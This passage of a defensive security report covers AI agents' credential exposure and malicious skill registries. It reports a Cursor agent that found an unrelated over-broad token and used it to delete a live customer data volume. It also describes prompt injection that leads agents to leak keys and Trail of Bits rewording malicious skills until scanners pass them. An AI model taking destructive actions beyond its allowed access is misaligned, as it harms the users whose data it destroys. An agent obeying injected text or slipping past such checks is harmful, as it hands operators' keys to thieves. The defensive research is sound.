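The operator should compare the canary alarms with the logs, because either may miss part of the attack. The Brussels machine that used a canary credential on 3 September doesn't appear in the decoys' logs. On the same day, other machines used stolen canary credentials from addresses that hadn't been used to steal them. hrbrmstr attributes those attempts to a different operator. Blocking the address from which a key was used may therefore not block the machine that stole it.

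Without alarms, it is hard to spot an attack in the logs in time. Tracebit cites a case from Google in which an ARTEX agent produced 240 log entries while trying to go from database access to control of the server. In another case, an agent listed more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. Such activity leaves many traces, but someone still has to notice them among everything else that happened that hour. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

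| Signal | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a canary credential | Someone or something obtained that credential and tried it | Who did it, how they got it and what else they took |
| The server returned a key file to a stranger | The keys in the file have leaked | Whether anyone has used them yet |
| A crawler's address fails the check | The visitor gave a false identity | Who sent it |
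| Dozens of calls arrive within a second | Software sent them | Whether a language model chose them |
| A visitor uses unfamiliar tools correctly and changes its plan after failures | Nothing for certain, but an agent is likely | Whether a person was directing it |
| A build step takes minutes longer than usual | Something changed in that step | Whether the cause was an attack or a slow network |
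| An account calls itself an autonomous agent | Only that its owner wrote this | Whether it is true |

This invented example shows how the signals combine. At 03:12 an alarm goes off because someone on a rented cloud server has used the canary from the agent's credentials folder. The folder isn't on the web, and the server log shows no request for it. The log of outgoing connections shows that a skill's script contacted an unknown address at 03:11. The thief probably got the canary through the skill, but the log would have to include the data sent to prove it. The operator should assume that the thief also has the real keys in the folder, even though none has been used.

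### Sharing indicators with other operators

An indicator is a detail that helps others recognise the same attacker, such as an address, a domain or the hash of a malicious file. Operators who compare records can spot a campaign even if each of them saw only a single visit. Amazon can compare records across its whole network, and it notified customers who might have been affected by the ARTEX agents, but a small operator depends more on public warnings.

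The hackerbot-claw advisory is a good model. Robinson dated it 1 March, while the campaign was still active, and marked it as free to share. By 3 March it had reached a second security mailing list. It describes the attacker's methods and the unsafe settings instead of relying on addresses, so a project could use it even after the attacker moved to a new account.

Addresses go out of date much faster. The GrokBot harvester used six addresses in six days, all rented from a provider that also serves honest customers. Names last no longer, since anyone who forks the code can easily change the "artex-" prefix Cloudflare found in script names. A report that shares an address should therefore give the exact time of the activity and a date after which others should stop blocking the address. It should also describe the behaviour, such as one visitor requesting dozens of key files under changing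 crawler names.

Operators should remove real keys and private prompts from anything they share. They should also not reveal which of their credentials are canaries, since a thief who knows will avoid the canaries.

### Reviewing code from strangers before it runs

The hackerbot-claw attacks ran before anyone accepted the code, so reviewing it at acceptance would have been too late. Robinson recommends that a maintainer approve each outside contribution before any workflow runs it. Tests of a stranger's code should have no access to secrets and no permission to change the project. The same limits have to cover workflows triggered by comments, because in at least two of the projects any GitHub user could start a workflow by posting one.

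The reviewer has to look at more than the changed lines. In the attack on a Microsoft project, the visible change was a single character, and the malicious command was in the branch name, the label for the proposed version. In the DataDog attack, it was in file names. Changes to workflows and files that instruct agents, such as CLAUDE.md, need approval from a maintainer who knows what they do. An AI reviewer can help find problems, but it should take its instructions from the project's existing files, not from the contribution it is judging.

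Sharma argues that manual controls can't keep up with automated attacks, and Upwind makes a similar claim. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a tool that blocks unexpected connections from workflows. StepSecurity's own evidence only weakly supports the claim. In ten days, hackerbot-claw opened about a dozen pull requests across seven projects, few enough for people to review, and it succeeded because the workflows ran before anyone had reviewed the requests. In a campaign with thousands of requests, however, automatic limits would have to stop most of the attacks.

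Human approval and automatic rules are both worth having, because people approve bad code and rules miss new tricks. Within nine hours of the attack, DataDog's maintainers added a check on who could start the workflow and reduced its permissions. Honest newcomers will wait longer for their tests to run. A small project may find the delay hard to justify, but it helps protect the keys stored on the machine that runs the tests.

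## Keeping keys out of a deceived agent's reach

Some deceptions will succeed despite every check, because a model can misread a post and a reviewer can miss a line in a skill. The harm then depends on what the deceived agent can read and do. Many agents can read more keys than their operators realise, often because the skills they use handle keys carelessly.

### How skills leak keys

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a marketplace that listed 170,226 in February 2026. They searched the sample for text and code that handled credentials and found 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container holding fake keys, three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task that included hostile text, such as a web page with an instruction to print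 the key.

Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously. They judged 437 vulnerable through negligence and 83 malicious, together 3.1% of the full sample. The other 907 sent credentials only where their documentation said they would.

By Chen and colleagues' classification, 283 of the 520 affected skills showed signs of leaking credentials in at least two of three ordinary runs, so filtering out hostile posts would not have helped with those. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run and counted as vulnerable because they leaked after reading hostile text. Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 leaked during normal use and that the other 54 had keys in their published files, but "normal use" is too strong given how those 237 were classified.

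The researchers sorted 1,708 separate issues into ten patterns, four from negligence and six from malicious intent.

| Cause | Pattern | What happens | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Information exposure | A script prints a key in a log or debugging message | 1,007 |
| Negligence | Hardcoded credentials | The developer leaves a real key in the published files | 249 |
| Negligence | Insecure storage | The skill puts a key in a command or web address that other programs can see | 110 |
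| Negligence | Artifact leakage | A key stays behind in a temporary file or the command history | 5 |
| Intent | Remote exploitation | The skill gives an outsider control of the machine | 176 |
| Intent | Defence evasion | The skill disguises its commands to get past scanners | 116 |
| Intent | Credential compromise | The skill steals keys or tricks someone into supplying them | 28 |
| Intent | Data exfiltration | The skill records keystrokes or sends data to the attacker | 12 |
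| Intent | Resource hijacking | The skill mines cryptocurrency on the user's machine | 4 |
| Intent | Persistence | The skill keeps the attacker's access open after it has finished | 1 |

Some of the malicious patterns, such as cryptocurrency mining, don't leak keys in themselves. They are in the list because the researchers classified everything the 83 malicious skills did, and more than a third of those skills combined several patterns.

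The most common pattern comes from debugging. Developers often have a script print its settings or login tokens while they test it, then forget to remove the line. This does much less harm in ordinary software, where the text appears in a terminal window on the developer's own machine. In an agent program, the text enters the model's context, and the model can then repeat any key in it. One skill for Google's office applications printed both the token that gave access to the user's account and the token for renewing that access. An attacker who could get the agent to repeat its recent output would have had both.

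Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove anything that looks like a key from a script's output before the model receives it. Such a filter takes little work and would catch most of these accidents, but it would miss a key in an unfamiliar format.

Hardcoded credentials usually put the skill's developer at risk rather than the operator who installs it. Deleting a key from the code isn't enough, because other people have already copied the project. After developers removed their keys, the researchers still found them in more than 50 independent copies. They also found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of the hardcoded cases and conclude that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding credentials. This evidence is weak because they don't give the same figure for skills without leaks.

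The 3.1% figure may be too low because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and couldn't follow a key from one variable to another. The figure also comes from a single marketplace.

### One request, three ways to hold the key

A skill can leak only the keys it can reach, so it matters where the operator keeps keys. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) lists the usual places: a .env file in the project folder, the settings of a tool server, the command history, or a chat where someone pasted in a token the agent had asked for. Dodds's company sells an alternative to storing keys this way, but the list matches what infostealers search for.

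Suppose an agent needs yesterday's orders from a shop's payment service. If the API key is stored in a local file, the agent program loads it into the environment, and a script sends it with the request. Any program that the agent starts can read the key. The model can also read it if a script prints it or a hostile post persuades the agent to open the file.

A secrets manager is a service that stores keys in encrypted form and returns them to programs that identify themselves. The script fetches the payment key from the manager and adds it to the request. The operator no longer has a permanent copy on the disk, can replace the key in one place, and can see which program fetched it. But as the Japanese technology site @IT points out, the agent still holds the key, just as it would with a .env file. A deceived agent can also request the key from the manager.

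With a credential broker, the script sends the request for yesterday's orders without a key. The broker checks whether the agent may make this request, adds the key, calls the service, and returns only the orders.

| Where someone could read the key | Local file | Secrets manager | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk of the agent's machine | Yes | No, but a login for the manager may be there | No, but a token for the broker may be there |
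| Environment and memory of the agent's programs | Yes | Yes, after the script fetches it | No |
| The model's context and the transcripts | Yes, if a program prints it | Yes, if a program prints it | Only if the service's reply contains it |
| The manager or broker itself | Not used | Yes | Yes |
| The payment service | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column assumes that the agent can't read the broker's files or memory. If the agent and the broker run under the same user account on the same computer, an agent that can run commands may be able to read them. The broker should therefore have its own account or, better, its own machine.

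Help Net Security's *Byoky* describes a free broker for model-provider keys. The broker keeps the keys encrypted on the user's device, gives each application a session token, and makes the calls to the provider itself. Agents such as OpenClaw connect through a local program that rejects requests without a valid token. The user can set a spending limit for each application and revoke its access with one click. Byoky also alters some requests so that other companies' agents pass Anthropic's checks on subscription accounts, which matters to operators who want to stay within Anthropic's rules.

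Another design gives the agent a key that looks real but doesn't work. In *AWS Security Digest #260*, zabuqasem describes a program that accepts requests signed with fake AWS keys, checks them, and re-signs them with the real ones. Existing software then needs few changes, and a thief who copies the agent's key gets nothing useful.

An operator can tell which kind of system they are buying by asking whether the agent ever receives the real key. They can't tell from the product name, because vendors use words like "vault" for both kinds. For services that no broker supports, a secrets manager is still better than a file, particularly if the key has narrow permissions and expires soon.

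### What a deceived agent can still do

A broker prevents key theft but not misuse. If a hostile post persuades the agent to request every customer's address, and the agent is allowed to request addresses, the broker will supply them. So the operator also has to limit what each key permits.

Dodds describes an incident in April 2026 that involved no attacker. An agent in the programming tool Cursor was working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent decided to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume. In a file unrelated to its task, it found a token for the hosting company, Railway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token allowed any operation on the account. The agent used it to delete a volume that held live customer data. PocketOS's founder said the deletion took nine seconds. About three months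 of data were missing until Railway restored them from its own backups.

With a broker, the agent wouldn't have found the token. But if the broker had held the same unrestricted token and passed on any request, the agent could still have deleted the volume. A token limited to managing domain names would have prevented the loss even if it was stored in an unprotected file.

The service that receives the call is the best place to enforce such limits, because a deceived agent can't override them there. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example in which sales and finance staff use the same agent. Each request carries the employee's identity, and the database returns only the records that employee may see. A salesperson who asks for invoices gets none, even if the agent has been deceived. AWS warns that its document search applies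 this filter in the application layer, and recommends separate document collections for operators who need stricter isolation.

A broker can narrow access further by offering a few fixed actions, such as looking up one customer, instead of passing on any request. @IT recommends separating read-only actions from those that change something, and requiring human approval for irreversible ones such as payments. The operator has to predict what the agent will need and will sometimes miss something, so the agent will fail at some legitimate tasks until someone extends its permissions.

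Expiry works well against forgotten keys. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the chief executive of Token Security says that 65% of the tool-using chatbots his company examined had never been used but still held working credentials. Token Security sells products for this problem, and the share may be lower elsewhere. Still, letting a key expire after a month without use causes its owner almost no trouble.

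Expiry helps less against a fast attacker. zabuqasem's digest cites experiments in which agents went from a leaked AWS key to stolen files in about a minute, so even a one-hour token would have given them enough time. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a copied token, but a deceived agent that is still running can keep getting new ones, so the operator has to stop the agent separately.

The service should also reject a key that arrives from an unexpected address and limit how many requests it accepts with each key. Columbus Post reports that Cloudflare investigated a case in which a stolen token had neither restriction, and attackers used it to send about 400 requests for database copies within an hour. Cloudflare didn't confirm whether any of the requests succeeded.

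Limits on outgoing connections make it harder for a deceived agent to send anything to a stranger. The operator lists the addresses the agent needs, and a firewall outside the agent's control blocks the rest. The block has to cover the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, since these can also carry data out. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that one Amazon sandbox allowed such lookups even when set to have no network access. Amazon said this behavior was intended and recommends a stricter network mode and a filter for lookups.

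An agent can still leak data through an approved address. For example, an agent allowed to post to GitHub can post a customer list there. The Moltbook posting rules, which require checking each message for secrets before publication, are useful for any service where strangers can read what the agent writes.

### When one system holds many keys

Brokers leave a thief fewer places to find keys, but they put many keys in one place. AI gateways, which the ARTEX agents searched for, show how dangerous that can be. LiteLLM, one of the most widely used, is an open-source program that the security company Wiz found in about a third of cloud environments, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Nearly one in ten of the LiteLLM gateways open to the internet still accepted the default key.

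On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM that let ordinary users of the gateway do things that should have required an administrator. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that the first let any user, even one with read-only access, change the gateway's configuration. The user could then read files on the server, replace the administrator's password or run code. The second let a user choose which server LiteLLM sent a request to. LiteLLM still added the provider's key, so a user who named their own server received the key.

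The second flaw shows why a broker must check the destination as well as the request. Kody, the broker Dodds's company sells, adds a key only to requests to addresses the user has approved.

TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives the two flaws official severity scores of 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10, which count as high and medium, although press reports called both critical. In a gateway whose main purpose is to hold keys, a medium flaw that exposes them deserves the same urgency as the high one. LiteLLM had fixed both by 17 April, according to Clubic's *LiteLLM*, so operators who update regularly had been safe from them for six months. Other operators may not know they run LiteLLM, because some products include it.

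Attackers did use a third flaw. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed the attacks in June. The flaw let anyone with a valid LiteLLM key, however limited, run commands on the gateway's machine. A broker's main benefit is that the limited token an agent holds should be of little use to a thief, but on an unpatched gateway that token gave access to every provider key stored there.

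In the worst incident, on 21 October, attackers used LiteLLM's own release process to publish a version containing an infostealer. It was available for just under two hours on PyPI and a little over two and a half hours as a ready-made server image. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attackers had used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. LiteLLM believes they took the engineers' access tokens from the logs of its own gateway, which was reachable from the internet. Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, and a gateway that logs complete responses also stores the token.

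LiteLLM was still investigating when it gave this account. If the account is right, the leak resembles the printed keys that Chen and colleagues found, except that the keys ended up in a log instead of the model's context. Operators should therefore keep the full text of requests and responses out of a gateway's log unless they need it, and should protect any log that contains it as carefully as the keys.

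A list of approved addresses would probably have stopped the infostealer from sending its data to a domain that only resembled a legitimate part of LiteLLM. The list might not have stopped a second component, which checked a file on GitHub for further code to run, because many developers' machines need access to GitHub.

An earlier poisoned release, in March, was online for about 40 minutes. The security company Hudson Rock later linked an archive of data stolen in that attack to 2,488 company domains. A link to the archive doesn't prove that a company lost a working key, but the number shows how widely a theft can spread through one popular gateway.

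On a cloud platform, one agent's credentials can give access to other agents even if their keys are stored separately. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents on AWS. Each agent has a role, which is a set of permissions in the owner's account, and gets temporary credentials for that role from an internal address. Researchers at Zenity Labs showed that a single prompt could make a publicly accessible agent fetch its own credentials and hand them over. SC Media reports that the default role was so broad that these credentials also gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), an attacker could also change the other agents' long-term memory and so keep influencing them after the first agent was secure again.

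Unit 42 had reported a similar problem to Amazon in November 2025, a month before Zenity Labs did. The roles that Amazon's starter toolkit created automatically let an agent read another agent's memory if it knew the memory's identifier, a long name that was hard to guess. But the roles also let the agent download the other agent's program files, where Unit 42 found the identifier.

Amazon told Unit 42 that nobody should use these roles in a production system, and added a warning to its documentation. By February 2026 it had also changed how agents get their credentials. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* explains that the new method requires a session token, which an attacker usually can't obtain by tricking an agent into making a web request. Any code running inside the agent's virtual machine can still get the credentials. The excessive permissions remained until at least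 September, according to SC Media. Anyone who set up agents before then should check their roles, since correcting the default may not change existing roles.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two later flaws that let an attacker run commands in AgentCore's code sandbox. The attacker couldn't escape the sandbox, and the possible damage depended on the permissions of the role attached to the sandbox. The researchers advise attaching no role if the code doesn't need AWS. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that in December 2026 Amazon announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity. With separate identities, an operator can give each agent narrow permissions and see which one made a call, but the operator still has to choose those permissions.

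For someone with one agent and a few keys, a small broker on a private network is clearly better than keeping the keys in a file. A company with hundreds of agents should divide them among several gateways, so that a flaw or a stolen administrator password exposes only some of its keys. It should also keep the gateways off the public internet and remove unused accounts. Check Point, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM*, also recommends testing whether the limits on users' permissions work. One way is to log in with the least privileged account and try an administrator's action.

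### What a spending cap saves

Suppose someone steals a model-provider key and uses it to run models at $2,000 an hour. The operator notices after six hours and cancels the key, so the bill is 6 × $2,000 = $12,000. If the provider had capped charges on the key at $20 an hour, the bill would have been 6 × $20 = $120.

These prices are invented, but they show how the amount a thief can spend depends on both the cap and the time to detection. The table assumes that the thief spends as much as possible and that the cap resets one hour after the first stolen call.

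| Time until the operator cancels the key | Cost without a cap | Cost with a cap of $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $333 | $20 |
| 1 hour | $2,000 | $20 |
| 6 hours | $12,000 | $120 |
| 24 hours | $48,000 | $480 |
| 3 days | $144,000 | $1,440 |

Without a cap, the operator would have to cancel the key within 3.6 minutes to keep the loss to $120. Few people can do that, even with an alarm on their phone. With the cap they have six hours, so they could be asleep for most of that time and still cancel the key before the loss exceeds $120. A second cap of $100 a day would reduce the loss over three days from $1,440 to $300.

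The table measures time from the start of the spending, which may be long after the theft. In the October attack on LiteLLM, Wiz saw the thieves begin testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines. An operator who heard of the malicious release and replaced the keys within that time could have avoided any bill. Heavy use of Permiso's leaked key didn't begin until weeks after the leak, but the GrokBot harvester tried its keys within seconds.

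A cap can also help the operator detect a theft sooner. A thief spending $2,000 an hour uses up the $20 in 36 seconds, and the operator's agent can't make another call with that key until the next hour. An agent that suddenly stops working is hard to overlook. But a thief, or a fault in the agent, can keep it out of action for as long as the key stays valid. An operator whose agent does urgent work needs a spare key with its own small cap.

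The right spending cap depends on how much the agent spends in legitimate use. If it normally spends $4 an hour and never more than $12, an hourly cap of $20 leaves room for unusually heavy use. An agent whose costs vary a hundredfold needs a higher cap, or separate keys for routine and expensive tasks. An alert at $20 can't replace a cap, because spending continues until someone reads it.

The provider account also needs its own cap, because a cap set in a gateway or broker applies only to requests that pass through it. A thief who extracts the provider's key, as the second LiteLLM flaw allowed, can call the provider directly and avoid that cap.

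No spending cap would have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the data with one cheap call, and copying a customer database may cost only a few cents. When a key can access data or delete something, the operator has to rely on narrow permissions, since the harm may be complete before any alarm goes off.

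## Auditing a shared registry

Limits on keys and permissions reduce the damage a malicious skill can do, but each operator still has to discover the skill alone. Someone who audits the registry can protect all operators at once. In late January 2026, Rufio, the agent that Permiso ran on Moltbook, scanned 286 skills on ClawHub in the first such audit credited to an agent.

### Rufio and the weather skill

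Rufio used YARA, a free tool that malware researchers use to search files for patterns. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or code and states which combinations count as a match, and the tool reports every file that matches. For example, a rule could flag any file that mentions both ".env", the usual name for a file of keys, and a website that collects data sent by anyone's programs.

YARA doesn't run a skill or interpret its meaning, so it can search hundreds of skills quickly, and anyone who applies the same rule to the same files gets the same result. But it finds only what the rule's author thought to look for. For example, the rule above would not match a skill that instructs the agent to "back up its settings" to an unfamiliar address.

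Specter (2026), in *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library*, reports that the scan found one malicious skill, which claimed to provide weather forecasts. The skill read the .env file where most agents then kept their API keys and sent the contents to webhook.site, a public service that records whatever it receives.

Specter's article is second-hand, but independent evidence exists for a skill of this kind. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), published six days later, describes a skill called "rankaj" that presented itself as a "Weather Data Fetcher". It fetched real forecasts but also sent the .env file to webhook.site with the weather data. This is probably the skill that Rufio found, although VirusTotal doesn't mention Rufio. VirusTotal also found a second weather skill, "evilweather", whose command displayed the London forecast and then tried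 to give the attacker a permanent login to the machine.

Rufio's scan found one malicious skill in 286, or about 0.3%, but ClawHavoc's mass uploads made that figure out of date within days. Koi Security's audit on 1 February covered ten times as many skills. Either the registry grew extremely fast or Rufio scanned only part of it, although Specter writes that the scan covered every skill. An audit result therefore needs a date and a list of the files it covered.

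### What eudaemon_0 proposed

An agent account named eudaemon_0 publicised the discovery on Moltbook. According to Live in the Future's *335 Poisoned Skills, 300,000 Exposed Agents*, the post was titled "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary" and eventually received 7,909 upvotes. The post estimated that a popular-looking skill would compromise 126 agents, based on the assumption that a tenth of the 1,261 agents then on Moltbook would install it. It proposed signed skills, provenance chains, permission manifests and community audits.

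A publisher signs a skill with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. This would stop an impostor from passing off an altered copy as the original author's work. It would not have exposed the weather skill, because an attacker can sign their own malware. eudaemon_0 wanted Moltbook to verify authors' identities, but then anyone who stole an author's Moltbook key could have impersonated that author on the registry too.

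ClawHub has not adopted signing. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenClaw and NVIDIA, lists it as proposed. ClawHub calculates a hash of each upload, which identifies the files but not their author. NVIDIA includes signing in its own programme for verified skills, along with scanning and review. Without a signature to check, the word "verified" in a description means very little, since anyone can type it, as ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out.

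A provenance chain records who wrote a skill, who audited it and who vouches for it. Moltbook's agents call it an isnad chain, after the chains of transmission that Muslim scholars examine to judge whether a saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad is authentic. If each party signs an entry that includes the hash of the version it examined, the chain proves who made each statement and which version it was about. It doesn't prove that the auditor looked carefully, or that the author and the people vouching for the skill are different people. Agents need a reputation system to decide how much to trust an auditor.

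ClawHub has adopted a small part of this idea. Since June 2026 every skill has had a Skill Card, which shows who published it, what it can do, what ClawHub's scan found and where the files came from. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details instead of copying them from the publisher's description. But ClawHub is the only auditor on the card, so the operator has to trust its judgement.

A permission manifest is the publisher's list of the files, network addresses and commands a skill needs. The publisher can leave things out. The weather skill's manifest, for example, could have listed a connection to a forecasting service and omitted the key file. A manifest offers protection when the agent's software blocks everything not listed in it. The weather skill could then have read the keys only if its manifest listed the key file, and an operator could have seen that entry and refused the skill.

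Some agent programs enforce such declarations, some treat them as advice, and others ignore them. ClawHub has partly adopted manifests. It asks publishers to declare the permissions and keys a skill requires, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that the audit compares the declarations with the skill's contents. This comparison happens at the registry and doesn't restrict what the skill can do after installation.

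In a community audit, agents scan skills and publish the results. A published result is useful if others can repeat the scan. But a hundred agents running the same rule will all miss the same attack, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the first result. ClawHub accepts reports from users and has released its own scan results as a public dataset. Its audit pages show findings from NVIDIA, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own system, but have no section for scans by users' agents.

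### How ClawHub screens skills

ClawHub relied on user reports before it had automatic scanning. Any signed-in user can report a skill, for reasons such as suspicious installation steps or undeclared permissions. Under the early rules, ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it. This removed obvious malware without waiting for a moderator, but it also let one person with four accounts hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

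In February 2026 ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal. OpenClaw describes how this worked at first. ClawHub packed a skill's files into an archive, calculated its hash and checked whether VirusTotal had already analysed it. If not, ClawHub uploaded the archive. About 70 antivirus engines checked the files, and a language model called Code Insight read the whole skill and summarised what it did. ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight judged benign, added a warning to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.

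The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) confirms that ClawHub also began to rescan all active skills daily. Live in the Future's claim that ClawHub had no automated scanning in March is therefore wrong.

In June ClawHub added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA analysis tool that uses fixed checks and a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated and actual behavior. Its findings don't block a skill by themselves. ClawScan, an AI agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reviews them along with VirusTotal's results, the results of static analysis (a search for dangerous code patterns) and the publisher's history. It then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

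Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 | 1,355 | 13,633 | 26,470 |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 | 3,053 | 19,209 | 5,333 |
| Malicious | 206 | 150 | 26 | 14 | 50 |

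The scanners rarely agreed, mainly because they examine different things. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one and just 468 by all three. VirusTotal is good at recognising malware in a skill's files and flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector mostly detects skills with too much power or too little explanation. SkillSpector alone would have missed nearly all the skills that ClawScan judged malicious, and VirusTotal alone would have missed most of those that ClawScan judged suspicious.

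The table doesn't show which scanner is most accurate, because ClawScan read the scanners' results before reaching its verdicts, and the comparison includes no human judgements. The verdicts also cover different kinds of problem. One "malicious" skill was a browser tool that openly advertised ways to get past websites' bot checks, which mainly threatens the websites. One "suspicious" skill was a remote control for Roku TV devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had not properly disclosed that it could also take commands through Telegram.

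The operator sees a status on the skill's audit page, such as Pass, Review or Malicious, and a separate risk level for how much power the skill has. If ClawHub has no engine counts from VirusTotal, the page displays "No VirusTotal findings", which is easy to misread as a clean result but may mean that there was no result. In the May snapshot, 1,580 skills had no VirusTotal result.

### Trail of Bits' test

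When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it wrote that scanning was "not a silver bullet" and only "one layer" of several. After testing the scanners with four malicious skills of its own, Trail of Bits concluded in June 2026 that "they don't work".

The researchers tested ClawHub's scanners, an open-source scanner from the network company Cisco, and the three services that check skills for skills.sh (Gen, Socket and Snyk). Each of them let through at least one of the four malicious skills the researchers had built. Three of the skills took less than an hour to devise and build. The fourth took a few hours because the researchers had to adjust its wording until the scanners accepted it.

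The underlying problem is that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until one version passes the scanner. The attacker can test each version in private if the scanner is open source, or upload it and read the verdict.

If a scanner has a 90% chance of catching each of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 65% after 10 attempts, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44. Real attempts aren't independent. A scanner that recognises the basic method may catch every variation of it, while an attacker who can see why an attempt failed will do better than the formula predicts. A registry can't use a detection rate measured on old malware to predict how the scanner will perform against someone who has a copy of the scanner.

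A better scanner takes attackers longer to get past. Trail of Bits improved Cisco's scanner, including by adding a strict mode that rejects skills containing files it can't examine, but reports that the changes have no effect on its fourth skill. A registry also can't just make its scanner stricter, because some legitimate skills look dangerous. Anthropic's skills for Microsoft Office files include a workaround that Trail of Bits found about as suspicious as anything a skill could do.

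The test shows what a capable attacker can do, but it doesn't measure what share of real malicious uploads the scanners stop. Many attackers reuse the same malware and text, which scanners should be able to catch, though even this isn't certain. Unit 42 found that one of the two skills that copied ClawHavoc's method in May had a Pass from ClawHub and the other had no verdict.

Even when auditors detect a malicious skill, the registry has to act on their published findings for the audit to protect users. JFrog, another security company, had publicly identified one of Unit 42's five skills in March, but the skill was still available in mid-May, with a clean result from VirusTotal.

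OpenClaw is therefore right to describe scanning as one layer of defence, but a Pass gives much less protection than many operators probably assume. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations avoid public registries for sensitive work and use a collection in which named people approve every skill and every new version. It maintains such a collection, so it isn't a neutral adviser, but the advice follows from its results. A public registry can't approve every upload by hand, so it needs scanners to prioritise skills for human review.

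### Reading only the passages that matter

A language model can judge written instructions better than a YARA rule can, but having it read every skill in full takes a lot of compute, and it can easily miss a harmful line in pages of ordinary documentation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) addresses both problems with a detector called Locate-and-Judge.

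Attention is the set of weights that determine how strongly each part of a text influences a language model as it processes the rest. The detector is based on the idea that a malicious instruction can work only if the model gives it attention. It first splits a skill into headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A small model then reads the whole skill as if to follow its instructions, and the detector adds up the attention each piece receives. Only the five pieces with the highest totals go to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judges whether any of them is malicious.

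In the laboratory test, 21 of 141 skills contained a planted attack. The detector found 11 of them (52%) when it sent five pieces to the large model, and 12 (57%) when it sent ten. It raised no false alarms. The same large model found 10 when it judged every piece, and a strict search for text patterns, similar in principle to Rufio's scan, found four. The detector's advantage over the large model alone is one or two skills, so it could be due to chance. The saving in computation is more certain, because the large model reads much less.

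Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh and LobeHub, another registry, at an estimated cost of $34. Two of them reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand:

| Reviewers' judgement | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, with the purpose hidden | 82 |
| Malicious, with the purpose obvious | 49 |
| Tools for attacking other systems, often used in security research | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
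| Reviewers could not agree | 121 |

Of the 82 hidden malicious skills, 35 stole keys or other secrets and 34 installed malware. One offered to back up credentials securely and uploaded the user's private keys. Another analysed shares, but a single line in its settings sent every request through the attacker's server, which could read the requests and alter the answers. The skill needed no harmful code. Many of the false alarms were skills that warned users about malware, or test files containing fake keys, so authors who write about security are especially likely to be wrongly accused.

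The paper reports that 83% of the alarms were correct, but that figure counts only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms, leaving out the other 201. If none of those 201 counted as malicious, the share would be 36%.

By the paper's count, the detector's recall (the share of malicious skills it finds) was also 83%, or 109 of 131. The same large model found the other 22 by reading complete skills. Both methods may have missed some malicious skills, so the true recall is probably lower. The laboratory result of just over half is a safer estimate, although planted attacks may differ from real ones.

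The result for hidden malicious skills is more impressive. The detector found 68 of the 82, while the large model reading whole skills found 37. It was weakest on short installation commands, which accounted for 13 of its 22 misses, and a second scan of the full text could catch many of these. The paper reports that in a smaller comparison, SkillSpector found 13 of 65 malicious skills and Cisco's scanner found 10. That comparison is unfair to both tools because the sample came from skills that the researchers' own methods had already flagged.

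### Why most alarms can be wrong

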